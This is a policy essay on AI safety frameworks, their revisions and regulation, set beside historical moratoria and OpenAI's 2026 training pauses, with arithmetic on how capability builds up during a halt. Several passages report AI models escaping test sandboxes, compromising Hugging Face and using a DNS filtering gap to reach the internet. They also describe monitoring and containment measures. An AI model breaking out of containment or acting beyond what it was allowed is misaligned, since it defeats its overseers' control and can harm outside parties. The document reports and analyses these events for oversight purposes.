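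New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework. The bill legislators first passed required developers to review the framework every year and publish any material modification, but not to justify the change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so its rules on revising frameworks are probably similar.

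The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

None of these rules requires a regulator's approval before a developer raises a threshold, drops a safeguard or removes a promise to pause. The EU comes closest to limiting such changes, because the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office could object that a weakened framework no longer meets that requirement. In California, a developer generally only has to explain the change within 30 days.

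The duties to explain also allow vague answers. A company can justify a revision by saying that it made the requirements more flexible, without saying which ones. Zhu found no sign that California's law had made explanations more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are too few to show that the law made any difference. Zhu also found no published explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework, though the company may have met its legal duty somewhere Zhu did not look.

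California's law may not cover the best-known promises. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the law applies only to the compliance framework, the state could enforce that document, but Anthropic could still change the Responsible Scaling Policy without giving a justification. When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, it moved some of its security audit commitments to the compliance framework without telling readers.

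Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu tested the idea on the next revision, version 3.1, which made five material changes across 61 commitments. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's written explanations left two unclear or unmentioned.

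A redline marks a corrected date in the same way as a weakened promise, so someone would have to pick out the changes that matter. If the developer did this, it could again leave some out. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check, since it already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code.

The proposal would take little effort and make frameworks easier to follow. It wouldn't make them last longer, because a developer could still weaken any commitment as long as it listed the change. It would also work only if old versions stayed public. Anthropic's compliance framework comes with a list of changes for each of its four versions, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can no longer check the list against them.

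## Do temporary halts hold, and what follows them?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it, so its framework can't show what happens when people stop. But the nuclear powers did suspend weapons tests in 1958, the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014, and the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. In 2026 OpenAI halted part of its training twice. The three older halts ended very differently, or didn't end at all, largely because of who had to act before the activity could resume.

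### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to negotiate an end to nuclear tests, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. They stopped testing soon after the talks opened that autumn, though no treaty required it and each government was bound only by its own announcement. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume, but would give notice first. France had never joined the halt, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

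Nobody inspected the test sites during the moratorium. Governments could detect a large explosion in the air from abroad because it scattered radioactive dust, but a small underground blast could look like an earthquake, so the West wanted inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and discover how far it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure within the United States on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the country could test small battlefield weapons.

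On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* records Kennedy's complaint that it had done so "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States tested underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere again the following April. The moratorium had stopped explosions but not weapons design, so both sides had nearly three years of untested ideas to try. In 1962 countries carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

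The 1963 treaty that followed the moratorium banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to check from abroad. The treaty mostly worked against radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground, which counts as a return in new form if the harm was the arms race. The moratorium's contribution to the treaty is hard to judge because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime. A treaty banning all tests has been open for signature since 1996 but has not yet entered into force.

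### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In October 2014, after several safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, published the terms in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause applied only to federal funding, so laboratories with private money could carry on. The government encouraged scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily, and agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

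Officials enforced the pause by reading proposals. If an experiment could reasonably be expected to make one of the three viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, they withheld the money or steered the scientist towards experiments the pause didn't cover. Their judgements were sometimes disputed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that NIH staff decided hybrid coronavirus experiments in Wuhan fell outside the pause's definition. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful in mice engineered to have human genes. The group campaigns on this subject, and the emails are about how officials applied the definition, not where COVID-19 came from.

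The pause had no end date and was to last while the government worked out a policy. A federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and made its recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a six-page framework with eight criteria replaced it. One criterion required reviewers to agree that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

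When the US government lifted its pause on gain-of-function research, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose 2012 bird flu paper had helped start the controversy, was ready to resume. He told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his team had been identifying mutations in a system that did not use live virus, and would now propose testing how they affected virus replication. This was legitimate, and he still needed approval, but it shows how work on earlier steps can accumulate while a later step is halted.

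Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted stricter rules, called the framework a small step forward. He pointed out that a scientist could always pass the test of whether safer methods would work by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, which only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University said he would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended.

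Policy kept changing after the framework. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy, and Reason (2025) reported that September that a critic saw no practical reason for the delay.

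The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released in July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent, not just three viruses, and has no end date. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy acknowledges that only a new law could stop all such research in the United States, including privately funded work. It exempts purely computational research unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern is involved, so scientists may otherwise design dangerous viruses on a computer as long as nobody uses federal money to make them. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused while agencies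 wrote their own rules. This second pause, which began as an interim measure, has already lasted half as long as the first.

### Whaling since 1986

The whaling moratorium was also meant to be temporary. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to review the decision by 1990. In 1994 it adopted a method for calculating safe catches, but members never agreed on how to inspect whaling ships, so the method has not been used. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and Japan's 2018 proposal to resume commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27.

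The moratorium on commercial whaling bound only treaty members that accepted it. Norway objected, as the treaty allows, and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It then used a treaty article that lets members issue their own permits to kill whales for science. The treaty also requires permit holders to process the carcasses, so Japan could sell the meat.

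In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling permits were not for scientific research. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them. Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

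The whaling moratorium has lasted 40 years even though its loopholes were obvious and a major whaling nation left. Few countries still made much money from whales by the 1980s, which helped it last.

| Halt | Who was bound | How others checked | What happened if negotiators agreed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Three governments, by their own announcements | Detection from abroad, with no inspectors | Any of the three could resume at once |
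| Virus experiments | Federal agencies and the scientists they funded | Officials compared proposals with a definition | The pause continued until officials lifted it |
| Whaling | Members of the commission that had not objected | Mostly each country's own inspectors and reports | The ban continues |

The default in the last column explains a lot, but not everything. A country that badly wants to resume can leave a treaty, as Japan did. Nuclear weapons also mattered far more to governments than whale meat, so a three-quarters rule would probably not have kept the Soviet Union from testing in 1961.

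### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose the halt if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

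No major developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but OpenAI was following its own schedule and kept working on other projects. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released that December as a competitor to GPT-4. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

Still, some safety work happened during the six months. In July the White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Anthropic published its first safety framework three days before the proposed pause would have ended. Both fell well short of the audited, shared rules proposed in the letter. Supporters of a pause can argue that developers needed the time, while opponents can argue that the companies wrote safety policies without stopping.

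The letter had none of the features that kept the older halts going. It was not binding, and there was no agreed way to tell whether a model in training was more powerful than GPT-4. A company that stopped would also have had to trust its competitors to stop.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. On 7 August, it also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

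OpenAI's training pause was narrower than headlines such as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped some uses of models in research, and restored them one by one. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

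OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and expand its monitoring. It aimed for automated systems to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff were expected to stop the work if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

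OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company had released it by 11 September. On 20 September, another model escaped. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, an agent searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered this less serious than July's incident. Still, the August work had improved the company's ability to detect an escape more than its ability to prevent one.

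This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other products stayed in service. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

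OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when its own condition had been met, and the public evidence for all three comes from the company. But it changed how it trains models and discarded the training run in which the escape happened. Its strongest models now train without a live internet connection, and OpenAI uses other models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these attackers found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model's work stops automatically if monitors detect that it has reached the internet.

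OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, compared with the hour allowed in August. But someone has to give the order first, and in September the alarm took 18 minutes to reach staff.

The most important change may be to make stopping the default. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Work would then stop unless someone could show it was safe, much as commercial whaling stays banned unless members of the International Whaling Commission vote otherwise. For now, OpenAI is responsible for both making the safety case and judging it.

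OpenAI's competitors did less. Anthropic, which had three sandbox incidents of its own, moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither company was stopping. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Altman had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a joint pause with competitors, though agreement looked difficult.

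### How much builds up behind a halt

A halt on releasing models doesn't necessarily halt research, and we can estimate how much progress would accumulate in the meantime. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

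Suppose all developers stop releasing models for H months, time horizons normally double every d months, and research continues at a fraction r of its usual speed. When the halt ends, the new models will have a time horizon longer than the old ones by a factor of:

jump = 2^(r × H / d)

If research continues at full speed during a six-month halt, the exponent is 6 / 3.6 = 1.67 and the jump is a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2. If the halt halves the speed of research, the exponent is 0.83 and the jump is a factor of about 1.8. The table also includes a slower trend from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023.

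| Research during a six-month halt | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Half speed | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Stopped | No jump | No jump |

A 3.2-fold jump would take the public overnight from models that can do 27 hours' work to models that can do about 86 hours' work. Without the halt, a developer that released a model every two months would have reached the same point in three jumps of about 1.5 times each. A halt on release therefore removes the chance to learn from the models in between, though it doesn't make the models at the end of it any more capable.

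The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that developers release their best model as soon as the halt ends, and that outsiders can't use it before then, but companies already give some partners early access. It also assumes that progress on METR's tasks is a fair guide to progress in general, which is doubtful because most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A model with a time horizon 3.2 times as long therefore isn't necessarily 3.2 times as useful or as dangerous.

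The speed of research is the hardest number to guess. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. In a commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that the acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. A company that couldn't sell its newest model could still use it to develop the next one. But OpenAI's September pause stopped the use of its latest models with tools, and a halt like that would slow research considerably because so much of it now depends on AI.

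Developers might also catch up afterwards. During a halt, they could go on building data centres and collecting ideas to try, like the weapons designers before 1961. If research then ran at k times its usual speed, it would return to the old trend after:

catch-up time = (1 − r) × H / (k − 1)

After a complete six-month stop, a developer working 25% faster than usual (k = 1.25) would need 6 / 0.25 = 24 months to catch up. One working 50% faster would need 12 months. If the extra speed wore off before the developer caught up, some of the delay would be permanent. Nobody has good evidence on what k would be.

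OpenAI's pauses, 14 days in August and 11 in September, were too short to matter much. If all its research had stopped for those 25 days, its models' time horizons would have been about 15% shorter. For example, a model would have handled 23-hour tasks instead of 27-hour ones. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, because much of the work continued.

### Does a halt only delay?

Opponents of halts can make a good case from this record. The Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing with a burst, Kawaoka's team had its next experiments ready, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August pause. A developer that stops alone also falls behind, which is why Anthropic gave up its promise. If its competitors kept up the present pace, they would be 3.2 times ahead on METR's measure after six months.

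A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to build something that would otherwise come too late. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to develop. Without a halt, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold before it was ready. If capability research stopped completely for the first six months while work on the safeguard continued, they would grow only 3.2-fold, so the models would be much weaker when the safeguard arrived than they would have been without the halt.

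But if the halt also stops work on the safeguard, it gains nothing. The safeguard would then take 18 months, with capability research running at its normal pace for 12 of them, and models would again be ten times ahead. This is a danger with AI because researchers often need to run powerful models to learn how to make them safe. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. In August the company had dealt with the problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

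The virus pause was easier, since writing a 1,000-page assessment doesn't require making new viruses. The nuclear moratorium also gave negotiators and seismologists nearly three years to work on detection, and the 1963 treaty banned roughly the tests that governments had learned to detect on their own. Each halt produced something that outlived it, although the virus framework lasted only until the next policy. The halts don't deserve all the credit, however. OpenAI might have moved its training offline after the escapes without stopping anything, though its engineers would have been working on systems still in use.

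Before the halt ends, people also need to test what they build, as Inglesby wanted for the virus framework. OpenAI's August safeguards passed OpenAI's own review but failed to contain a model a month later.

The problem of competitors remains. OpenAI now wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the company hasn't said exactly where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. OpenAI argues that common rules would let each developer know what the others had to do. The company has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, as Meta does with TikTok, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

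### Limits on pace in Congress

A law could bind every AI developer in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This would reverse the usual default, but it alone wouldn't limit research. During a six-month wait for approval, a developer could use the unreleased model to train its successor.

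The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, the sort of inspection the Soviet Union refused in the 1950s. These evaluators would be needed because outsiders can't see the models a company keeps to itself.

Officials would then have to decide what to measure. They could use time horizons, but METR itself reports that capabilities become harder to measure as models improve, and a company could hold back on the measured tasks while advancing quickly on others. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its text prediction.

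Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. Under a limit of one doubling a year, they would reach only about 76 hours.
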